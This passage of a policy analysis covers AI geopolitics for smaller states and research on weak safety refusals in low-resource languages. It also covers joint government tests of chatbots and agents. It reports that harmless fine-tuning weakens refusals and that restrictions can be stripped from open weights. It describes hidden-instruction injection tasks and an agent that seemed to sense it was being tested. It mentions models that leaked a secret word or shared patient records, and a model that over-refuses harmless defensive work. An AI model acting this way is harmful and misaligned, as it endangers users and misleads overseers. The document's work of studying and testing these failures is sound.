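Companies in the American AI Exports Program get faster export licence reviews, priority access to federal credit, and help from American diplomats, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. For a country such as Ghana, which has recently needed a bailout, the credit could matter as much as the technology. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).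 Companies had submitted 78 proposals by the time applications closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

That number measures American companies' interest in selling, not foreign governments' interest in buying. The deadline fell on the day the Commerce Department, which runs the export programme, lifted its controls on Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that cutting off foreign users showed the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer was less pessimistic. He thought the order might be a one-off, though he advised companies to plan for suddenly losing a layer of their technology.

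Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the episode with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which happened while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The Obama administration declassified documents, commissioned an independent review and added safeguards for foreigners, but distrust of American technology persisted for years. The comparison probably fits Europe best. Elsewhere, a government with no good alternative may still buy from a supplier it distrusts.

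The bigger problem for smaller states is that buying chips, cloud and models as a package gives one foreign government influence over all three. The Commerce Department also plans "on-demand" groups of companies, which would supply only the layers each deal needs. A government could use one to buy chips and storage, run open-weight models on them and choose its own applications. That would make it much easier to change suppliers later.

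Buyers also need to know whether the offer will include the newest models. According to CEPA, Lutnick proposed at a G7 summit in France that "trusted partners" get privileged access to the latest models. CEPA warns that Washington could then grant or withdraw access as it pleased. Members of Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, might have a head start. Most smaller states would have to use older models or wait.

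### China's open-weight models and the dispute over Kimi K3

China offers smaller states models they can download for free. At the Geneva summit in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives promoted open-source AI to ministers from countries including Pakistan and Zambia, and offered to train people to use it. A week later, President Xi Jinping promised to help align technical standards through WAICO, a new China-led organisation.

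The offer became much more attractive on 16 July, after the Geneva summit, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July.

A model with free weights can still be expensive to run. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5,600 gigabytes of memory if stored at two bytes each, as Latam-GPT's are, so a single copy would need at least 70 H100 chips. Cape Town's entire infrastructure grant would buy about 100. Renting 70 at $5 an hour each would cost around $3.1 million a year. Engineers can compress a model to about a quarter of its size with some loss of quality, which would cut the minimum to 18 chips and the rent to about $790,000 a year.

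Most smaller states would therefore use K3 through someone else's servers or choose a smaller model. Renting access to K3 is still safer than relying on a closed model, because several companies can host the open weights and a customer can switch between them.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, said his office had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States, according to the summary accompanying CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

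Kratsios's statement didn't include the evidence. Fable 5 was open to the public for three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3 came out, so Moonshot could have used its answers to refine a nearly finished model but could hardly have built one from scratch with them. Moonshot might also have had access by other means, since CEPA mentions reports that China had obtained Mythos.

The dispute matters to smaller states mainly because of what Washington might do next. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had already considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials blocked that idea and draft Commerce Department rules from 2025, but by July support for a ban was growing again. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports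 that the White House accused Moonshot while continuing to defend open-weight models in general.

A hosting ban could stop an American cloud company from running K3 for a Ugandan ministry, and threats of sanctions might deter other hosts, though the ban couldn't remove K3 from a machine in Kampala. A country that chose a Chinese model to avoid American control could therefore still be subject to it if it relies on cloud hosting.

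Smaller states also have doubts about Chinese models. Capelouto found many officials in Geneva wary of developers that don't disclose their training data and of answers that follow Beijing's line on sensitive subjects. A red team found that China's position on Taiwan could affect the answers of a DeepSeek-based assistant for research on semiconductor policy. Western models have built-in attitudes too, and users can at least try to change a model's attitudes if its weights are open. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network, but the head of the country's ICT Commission still told Capelouto that "America leads the pack".

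### Does dependence spread safety rules or weaken them?

A country that uses a model through an API gets the supplier's safety rules automatically. When Anthropic added its new filter to Fable 5, the filter applied in Zambia as well as in the United States. Zambia's government didn't have to adopt a policy, hire testers or even know about the change. In this limited sense, dependence spreads safety measures faster than a treaty could.

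But the supplier and its government design those measures around their own priorities. Anthropic promised to give American officials early access to its models, share information about misuse and let them test new safeguards. It made no such promise to the other countries where people use the same models. A smaller state benefits from the tests but may not see the results.

Strict safeguards can also hinder the people who protect a country's computers. Fable 5 deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, including some ordinary defensive work. Mythos 5 allows more, but only for selected organisations. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that Project Glasswing had at first admitted only American participants. A national cybersecurity team outside the programme has good reason to want a capable model with fewer restrictions, and Kimi K3 may be the best one it can get.

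Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists a lack of guardrails among K3's main features, along with its low cost and coding ability. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove the restrictions it does have. A Ugandan developer can use this ability to reduce Chinese censorship, but so can a criminal who wants to remove protections against helping with cyberattacks. No supplier monitors private machines for misuse, and nobody can recall the model if it proves dangerous.

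All this also applies to Llama, Mistral and Gemma. A government that switches from an American API to an American open-weight model loses the supplier's monitoring, just as it would if it switched to Qwen. For safety, whether the supplier or the user controls the weights often matters more than which country the model comes from, although the original developer's safeguards and testing are still important.

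There is little sign so far that smaller states choose open models because they want weaker safeguards. When CNAS's data ended in June, Llama was already the most common base, and Qwen was in use in Uganda and Egypt. Cost, local languages and fear of losing access are enough to explain those choices. Having fewer controls is a side effect, and the June order gave governments another reason to accept it.

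Washington could make the side effect worse by trying to suppress Chinese models. If American clouds stopped hosting K3, some users would move it to private machines or less careful hosts, where misuse would be harder to detect. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes instead that every model, American or Chinese, pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the American market. A smaller state on its own has too few customers to impose such a condition on Moonshot or Meta, but it could require comparable tests before its own ministries use a model.

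## How safe national models are in local languages

A ministry that required safety tests would have to run them on the adapted model and in the languages its citizens use, because the original developer's results may not hold for either. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, including those that make it refuse dangerous requests, and most models learned to refuse mainly from English examples.

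Researchers have only begun to measure how safe models are in the languages of smaller states. For *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues searched roughly 1,500 papers and found 50 relevant ones. They conclude that safeguards are generally weaker in languages with little digital text, and that African languages have fewer safety tests than other multilingual regions. Some of the starkest evidence they cite is from Yong and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT-4's safeguards failed for 79 percent of harmful requests in languages with little text, compared with under 15 percent in languages with plenty. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer results are more mixed.

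### How models learn to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text in a very large collection, but this does little to teach it to refuse requests. They then train it on examples of good answers, including refusals, and on people's ratings of its answers. Most of those examples and ratings are in English.

This training leaves a pattern inside the model that researchers can find. They record the numbers in a middle layer while the model processes harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other to get what is called the refusal direction. If a harmful request in Hausa shifts these numbers in the same direction as one in English does, the model will probably refuse it. Otherwise, the model may interpret the request correctly and still answer it.

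Fine-tuning a finished assistant can weaken its refusals, because the new training adjusts the same parameters for another purpose. A project that starts from the base model, the version before the developer's safety training, inherits few refusals. Latam-GPT builds on the base model of Llama 3.1, according to *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, so whether it refuses a dangerous request depends mostly on its own team's fine-tuning.

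The Chichewa model made by Zamir and colleagues combines the two approaches. Their merger formula adds back the change made by the developer's tuning, α(I − G), which should carry over some refusals. It also adds the change made by the Chichewa training, β(E − G), which could weaken them. So although they write that merging preserves safety behaviour, the merged model needs its own safety test.

### Fine-tuning on harmless text

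Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured how fine-tuning on harmless text affects a finished assistant's safety. They used an AI model to generate 1,000 everyday questions and answers in English, checked that none touched on dangerous subjects, and translated them into eight other languages, including Hindi, Tagalog and Irish. They then used this text to fine-tune small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, three model families that national projects build on. They tested each model on 440 harmful requests in English and, if it had been fine-tuned in another language, on the same requests in that language.

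The study covers 357 models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the share of harmful requests that three of the smallest answered, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Training language | English test, before | English test, after | Local test, before | Local test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
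| | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | – | – |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Gemma became much less safe after training in any of the nine languages except Irish. Qwen appears to have become safer, but the training probably damaged it, since it also answered fewer harmless requests. After training in Hindi, Llama became less safe in English but safer in Hindi. Gemma's safety declined less with a gentler training setting, but it still answered between 36.8 and 44.8 percent of the harmful English requests, more than before training.

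Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters mostly changed less. One exception was the larger Gemma, which answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after Portuguese training. In English, the same model generally became more cautious after training in other languages. A team that tested it only in English could have concluded that the training had done no harm. Knowledge test scores were no guide either, because they could stay steady while a model's safety changed a great deal.

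The study's findings apply more directly to some national projects than others. The Chichewa model is the same size as the largest models tested, but Latam-GPT is many times larger, and its team trained it on far more text than the study's 1,000 short examples. Training on that scale could do more damage, or the larger model could withstand it better. Hawkins and colleagues also found that, in the small Llama and Gemma models, compliance in the local language rose more for languages with a lot of text online. This may seem surprising, but a model that can barely write Irish may be unable to give a harmful answer in it.

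### Refusals in African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the English refusal direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They machine-translated an existing set of harmful questions. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each question in terms more natural to their own culture. The models they tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

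For each model and language, the study calculates how much of the English signal remains:

retained signal = 100 × (e · v) / (e · e).

Here e is the English refusal direction, and v is the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the other language. The dot product is large when the two directions agree and negative when they oppose each other. A result of 100 would mean that harmful requests in Twi produce the full English refusal signal, and 0 would mean they produce none of it.

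In the main results for Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language retained less than 10 percent, while Llama in Swahili retained about 27 percent. With the literal translations, half of the 12 were negative. Rewriting the questions in local terms changed the result by at most about three percentage points, so unfamiliar cultural references were not the main cause.

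Native speakers also read the models' answers. Mistral gave one fluent Swahili answer to a harmful request, so it had evidently understood it and failed to refuse. AfriqueQwen, a model adapted for African languages, often failed to refuse even in English. That is worrying for national projects, which adapt models in much the same way. But the study doesn't compare AfriqueQwen with the model it was built from, so it doesn't show that adaptation caused the failures. The original model may have had little refusal training.

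The internal signal is only a rough guide to what a model will do. Oppong and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal, which averaged about 1 percent. The chance was highest in Hausa, at nearly 4 percent, even though Hausa retained almost none of the English signal. In Swahili it was about 0.2 percent. They give no English figure, so it is hard to say how much of the problem comes from language. The models also broke Amharic script into so many fragments that they may have garbled the question before any safeguard could respond.

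Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested how models respond to harmful requests in English and four other languages spoken in Nigeria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of the requests in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala. Igala has about 2 million speakers and very little text online.

With only 14 requests per language, a single answer changes the rate by seven percentage points, so the order of the four languages is uncertain. The drop from English is much larger, but some of it may come from the wording, because the English requests were blunt while those in the other languages came with a story or a cultural setting.

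### Models that are less safe in English

The strongest contrary evidence comes from commercial models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) put 315 requests to five families of closed models, ten times each in ten languages. They collected 1.9 million answers from 61 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how random its answers are. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

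The 22 configurations were all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of China's DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Most models appear four times with different settings, so these are far fewer than 22 separate models. Across its 16 configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

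The result held on a second set of questions, where 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, this time including eight from the GPT family. Before fine-tuning, the small open-weight models that Hawkins and colleagues tested also tended to answer fewer harmful requests in other languages than in English. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma, for example, answered 30.2 percent in English and 17.7 percent in Portuguese.

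Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing to separate several possible causes. Exam boards use similar models to tell a weak student from a hard question. In this version, the chance of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(a × [(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket describes the AI model: θ is its general safety, and δ is how much better or worse it does in a particular language. The second describes the request: b is its difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every request, and τ is any extra difficulty for this one request in this language. The multiplier a is larger for requests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply.

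A model can therefore be safer overall in Swahili than in English but still fail on particular Swahili requests. Such extra difficulty was most common in Javanese, where it affected 44 percent of the requests analysed, and Swahili, at 34 percent. In the other seven languages, it affected 17 to 27 percent. The worst cases more often involved physical crimes such as theft than abstract harms such as discrimination.

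### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they judge safety differently. Faruna's program searched for English phrases such as "unable to provide", so it would have counted a refusal written entirely in Yoruba as compliance. It also treated very short answers as likely refusals. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade every answer, and two people who checked 300 of them agreed with its safe-or-unsafe ratings at least 93 percent of the time. This method is much better, though GPT-5.2 may be less reliable in Twi or Igala, which the study didn't include.

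AI graders can also fail without anyone noticing. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) found that the grader in a Portuguese test refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer was. Earlier reports from the same Brazilian project were therefore based on fewer safety results than they appeared to be.

A model that doesn't understand a harmful question may answer with nonsense, which a grader will probably count as safe. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's answers for this and found that only 2.2 percent showed a failure to understand, too few to explain the gap with English. Confusion is a bigger concern for the small models in the African study, whose Twi answers included repeated text, copied questions and unprompted Bible verses.

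Mistranslation can also make a model look less safe than it is. In one translation, a question about stealing a car became one about warming it up. A model could answer the new question harmlessly and still be graded unsafe if the grader compared its answer with the original question. Native speakers rated 945 translations in the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of the test and found noticeable problems in 11 percent.

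Even so, translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ. Bad translations produced some of the most extreme results but not the general pattern. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found cultural mismatches in 12, such as references to American institutions that mean little elsewhere. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 original requests as mostly harmless, so a model could lose marks for answering them sensibly.

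The studies also cover different models and languages. Commercial companies can afford safety training in many languages, while Oppong and colleagues note that open-weight models of the size they tested have no explicit safety training in African languages. Swahili is the only African language in the larger study. A small open model's refusals are still probably weaker in Twi or Igala than in English, but there is little evidence. A ministry can't safely guess which language will have the weaker refusals in a large commercial model.

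### What national models have published

The copy of Latam-GPT's documentation on Hugging Face includes no safety scores. It says developers who build services with the model should add their own filters, tests and monitoring, and should not use it in health, education or justice without extra controls. The team promised a technical report explaining how it evaluated the model. Outside testers have so far focused on Latam-GPT's knowledge, and a blogger who compared it with Llama and Gemma did not test its safety.

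Kazakhstan's AlemLLM comes with detailed scores for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics in Kazakh, Russian and English, but its model page gives no safety test results. Astana Hub, the technology park that released the model, warns on the page that it may produce "inaccurate, biased, or unsafe content". The page also says that the licence prohibits harmful uses, but the standard Apache 2.0 licence it names contains no such ban. The model has probably had little outside scrutiny, since the page showed only five downloads in the previous month.

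Kazakhstan's state technology company, NITEC, lists several national language models, including AlemLLM. Another is Sherkala, a smaller model whose developers did publish a safety evaluation. A third, KazLLM, has 70 billion parameters and is meant for government services.

Uganda's model, Sunflower, has 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Its developers built both on Alibaba's Qwen 3. According to *Sunflower* (2025), the larger version is more accurate than its rivals in 24 of 31 Ugandan languages. That is an achievement for languages that most developers ignore, but accuracy doesn't show whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Acholi or Luganda.

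KazLLM and Latam-GPT both build on Meta's Llama 3.1. The model's documentation in Nvidia's software catalogue lists eight supported languages, including Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Thai. Meta strongly discourages developers from using the model for conversation in other languages unless they fine-tune it and add their own controls. Latam-GPT mostly stays within the supported languages, but Kazakh isn't one of them, so KazLLM's developers can't rely on Meta's safety work for the language they care about most.

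Responsibility for safety therefore passes from a model's developer to those who adapt and deploy it. Meta leaves safety in unsupported languages to whoever adapts Llama, and the Latam-GPT team leaves filters and testing to whoever deploys its model. The deployer may be a ministry that, like many public agencies in poorer countries, has no system for evaluating AI.

### Testing and repairing a national model

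Kazakhstan already has a suitable test in *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), which contains 5,717 requests written in Kazakh in the style of children and teenagers. GPT-4o refused only 28.2 percent of them overall, with rates ranging from 5.5 to 53.8 percent by subject. Each request has an English translation, so a tester could run both versions to find out how much of the low refusal rate is due to language. The developers plan to test more models, and AlemLLM and KazLLM would be obvious candidates.

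Better-resourced projects show that a small team can publish useful safety results. Menezes and colleagues at Brazil's national scientific computing laboratory compared their Manacá model, which has only about 1 billion parameters, with four other Portuguese-language models on the same questions. Even the low end of the uncertainty range for Manacá's safety score, 94.1 percent, was above the high end for all four of the other models. The team also published its code, data and failed attempts.

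Three of those failures involved preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning on examples of safe answers eventually worked. But in Portugal, preference tuning more than halved the rate of successful attacks on the national model across three tests, according to the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026). A method that works for one model may fail for another, even in the same language, which is another reason to test the finished product.

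Fixing safety gaps in local languages doesn't always take much data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, researchers found the layers that matter most for safety in a model with strong safeguards and copied them into a model for a low-resource language, with no further training. For smaller states, finding native speakers to write and check the examples may be harder than paying for the computing.

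### Local harm and catastrophic risk

Weak refusals matter most to the people who use a national model every day. A Kazakh teenager who asks about self-harm needs a careful answer, whether or not the model could help anyone build a weapon. Bad advice can also be dangerous even when the user has no bad intent. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for humans. Fixing that would require a model with better knowledge of Hausa and of the products, rather than one trained to refuse more.

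How much a model raises the risk of a catastrophe, such as a major cyberattack or a biological weapon, depends on what it adds to the tools attackers can already get. Latam-GPT adds very little. It is worse at general reasoning than the tuned version of Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, and attackers can remove the restrictions from any open-weight model. A capable criminal would have little reason to choose Latam-GPT even if it refused nothing.

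In Astana Hub's own tests, AlemLLM averaged 0.921 out of 1 in English, compared with 0.862 for GPT-4o and 0.908 for DeepSeek R1. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and R1 from January 2025, and R1's parameters are already public. The tests cover school-level mathematics, common sense and reading, so the scores are weak evidence of skill in hacking or biology.

This becomes less reassuring as the base models improve. If a government adapts a much stronger model, such as Kimi K3, and the new training weakens its refusals, a well-equipped group gains little, because it could already have removed K3's restrictions itself. But most people can't run a private copy of K3, because it needs too many chips. A public chatbot running the adapted model would give them access to a version with weaker refusals, possibly in English too. In the fine-tuning study, the small Gemma trained on Hindi answered 76.8 percent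 of harmful requests in English.

The government could still filter that service or switch it off, but it could not do this to copies of the adapted model that others had downloaded. The decision to publish the parameters therefore deserves more scrutiny than the decision to fine-tune.

How much testing a project needs depends on its base model. For a small model, a few hundred requests in English and in each local language, checked by native speakers, would catch the most likely problems at modest cost. A model built on K3 would also need expert tests for cyber and biological risks. Few smaller states could run these tests alone, though the evaluation network has begun testing models jointly in several languages.

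## Sharing tests of AI models between governments

Joint testing lets governments divide work that few smaller states could do alone. One institute might supply native speakers while another runs the models and designs the scoring. Most joint testing takes place in the evaluation network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### The evaluation network

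The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that isn't rich. Philip Thigo, its special envoy for technology, represented the country at the launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya's president had created the post only eight months earlier. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku admires this as strategic positioning, which suggests that national standing was part of the attraction.

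Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from the network's name. The UK government became its coordinator. Members now emphasise the science of measuring AI and the public trust that encourages people to adopt it. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, says that US participation is also meant to "counter authoritarian influence".

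In February 2026 members published eight points of agreement, one of which was that tests should consider different languages and cultures. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It guides outside testers through the work in order:

- Decide why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure.
- Choose an existing set of questions and check that it measures that.
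- Use the same scoring rules for every model.
- Record each change to the method.
- Compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgements.

The document is public, so a new institute in Ghana or Nepal can use it. But it doesn't explain how to build a new test, which a country must do if none exists in its language. It also doesn't cover attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of what is specific to testing AI agents. The network's two largest joint exercises covered these subjects.

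### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The network's first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, involved only American, British and Singaporean testers. The second, in February 2025, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

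Singapore led the work. The institutes agreed to cover violations of privacy, breaches of intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. They took 699 English prompts from three existing collections. Members then translated these into nine languages or corrected machine translations, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.

Singapore used its own testing software, Moonshot, to run the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups. A third AI model graded the answers, and then people from the institutes graded them too. When the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

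On average, one model gave safe and relevant answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. The published results don't show which model got which score. In most languages, the models did slightly worse than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent. They were weakest on jailbreaks, and at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

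The automated grader disagreed with people more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was highest in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15.0 percent). They disagreed most often about answers that started with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The automated grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer thought it helped the user run the test.

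Some questions didn't suit every country. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a question about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't test copyright there, because the poem's Canadian copyright expired in 2016. The results also rest mostly on a single run per language and a small number of reviewers, some of whom could see the automated grade before giving their own.

### Testing AI agents

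An AI agent can plan a task and carry it out with tools, such as an email account or a payment service. In July 2025 the network tested whether agents would commit fraud, leak private information or help with cyberattacks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fraud and leak tests worked. Singapore took most of the tasks from public collections and changed many from questions ("how can I do this") into instructions ("do this for me"). The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk. Members translated the 156 tasks into eight languages, including Hindi for the first time. They also had to translate parts of the tools' code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could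 stop working.

The tasks covered three situations:

- **A malicious user.** Someone asks the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. It should refuse.
- **A hidden instruction.** The user's request is harmless, but a file or website that the agent reads tells it to steal data or money. It should ignore that instruction and do the original task.
- **A risky ordinary request.** The user might ask the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. It should leave that one out or ask what to do.

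Across the nine languages, a large closed model passed an average of 46 percent of the tasks and a smaller open-weight model passed 23 percent. These rates are much lower than those in the earlier exercise, though the models and tasks were different. They reflect more than dangerous behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools. About 30 percent of harmless tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out.

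Grading was harder too. One AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually more lenient than the reviewers, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In at least seven cases in English, an agent also seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, and such an agent may behave differently with a real bank account.

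### What Kenya contributed

In the first of these exercises, Kenya's AI Safety Institute graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. Its reviewers found replies that mixed Kiswahili with English, and refusals that came only after the model had given part of the harmful instructions. In one case, a model said it would not reveal a secret word but still revealed it.

Kenya did more in the agent exercise. It wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and supplied the simulated tools for them. Its tasks made up about an eighth of all the fraud tasks. France was the only other country outside the two leaders to supply new tasks. Kenya also translated the full set into Kiswahili, graded the results and helped analyse records from the cyberattack tests.

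Its figures for Kiswahili show how much the kind of task matters:

| Situation | Tasks | Large closed model passed | Smaller open-weight model passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | 93 | 33% | 13% |
| Hidden instruction | 38 | 79% | 32% |
| Risky ordinary request | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| All tasks | 156 | 51% | 20% |

The larger model did slightly better in Kiswahili than its average across languages, but it still carried out most of the malicious requests at least in part. Kenya's reviewers also noticed that it sometimes shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them. This was a serious failure in a country that had banned most exports of health data.

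Kenya's section reports that the automated graders disagreed with people at rates of about 38 and 42 percent, slightly above the ranges in the main text. In the earlier exercise, the rate for Kiswahili was 5 percent or less. A grader that works for chatbot answers in a language may therefore be unreliable for agents in the same language.

Even after both exercises, many risks in Kiswahili remain untested. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, warn that people could mistake the agent test for a full assessment of safety in Kiswahili, although it did not cover ordinary harmful content or jailbreaks. The 2025 language exercise tested some of these, but on only two models, both now old.

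### What resources Kenya had

The same four Kenyans are listed as contributors to both exercises, out of 46 people in the first and 70 in the second. Australia had 14 people in the second and drew on five outside research groups and companies, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in the three exercises. It credits Kenya's institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but found no record of dedicated computing power or of Kenya running a model. The institute's legal position is less clear, because Kenya's national AI strategy says only that the country may "potentially" create an AI risk and safety institute, according to CIPIT's *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*.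 Money is probably also tight, since most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies (International Science Council, *Kenya AI*, 2026).

Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's part in both exercises as "extractive collaboration", meaning it supplied work and knowledge while other institutes controlled the models and most of the rules. Kenya's ten tasks added local risks to the agent test, but Singapore ran the tasks and decided how to score them. No published record gives Kenya a right to repeat the test.

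That label seems too harsh. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models in any of the exercises either, so Kenya's role may partly reflect a convenient division of labour. Adan and colleagues accept that the records can't show whether either country chose its role, and that some activities may have gone unrecorded. Kenya's staff are also credited as co-authors. The language exercise's questions, scoring tools and both models are public, so Kenya doesn't need Singapore's permission to rerun the Kiswahili test.

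A test of this kind wouldn't need much computing power either. Gemma 2 has 27 billion parameters and fits on one H100 chip. Even if each answer took a minute, one chip could run all 699 prompts in under 12 hours, and renting it at $5 an hour would cost about $60. Trained staff and the authority to decide what to test are harder to get than chips.

### What smaller states can add and what they lack

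The most obvious contribution smaller states can make is native speakers who can check the work of automated graders. These graders are least reliable in some of the languages that people in smaller states know best. Reviewers also need to know local law, slang and manners. A polite refusal in Japanese or Persian, for instance, may not include a direct "no", so a grader that looks for blunt refusals could miss it.

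Smaller states can also identify harms that testers elsewhere wouldn't think of. Kenya, for example, chose phishing and impersonation. Its new tasks are probably more informative about the risks to a Kenyan user than a translated question about a Japanese celebrity.

A third contribution is testing AI where people use it, which the joint exercises barely did. Singapore's institute has written about how to test a complete service rather than only the model inside it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A health ministry could run its own chatbot on realistic cases, with the filters and connection to patient records it uses in practice, and have nurses check the results. The ministry could do this better than any foreign institute, and could then share the results without exporting personal data.

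The main thing smaller states lack is access to models before release. Adan and colleagues looked at five African projects that measured what models can do, and none reported testing an unreleased model or the inner workings of a closed one. Their results therefore came too late to affect release decisions. Companies decide who gets early access, and they have the strongest reasons to give it to governments that can regulate them or that have expert testers.

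Computing power becomes an obstacle with the largest models. Renting enough chips to run an uncompressed copy of Kimi K3, for example, would cost about $350 an hour. Testing agents adds to the hours needed, because they take many steps to finish a task and good tests repeat each task several times. The network's guidance leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice, which matters more to Kenya than to Britain.

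Staff are probably the scarcest resource. The four Kenyans who graded answers about fraud can't also be experts in biological weapons, network security and every other language spoken in Kenya. France's institute advises testers with few resources to first ask what decision the test will inform, then run a small test to see whether a larger one is worthwhile. For most smaller states, this would mean testing the models their ministries plan to use and leaving tests for the most dangerous skills to larger institutes.

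Adan and colleagues recommend that each country in a joint exercise get direct access to the models for several years on written terms, lead and score at least part of the work, and be free to publish separately. Kenya could next run and score its own fraud tasks, which would cost little and show whether its team can manage a test without Singapore.

### Why results about dangerous skills stay private

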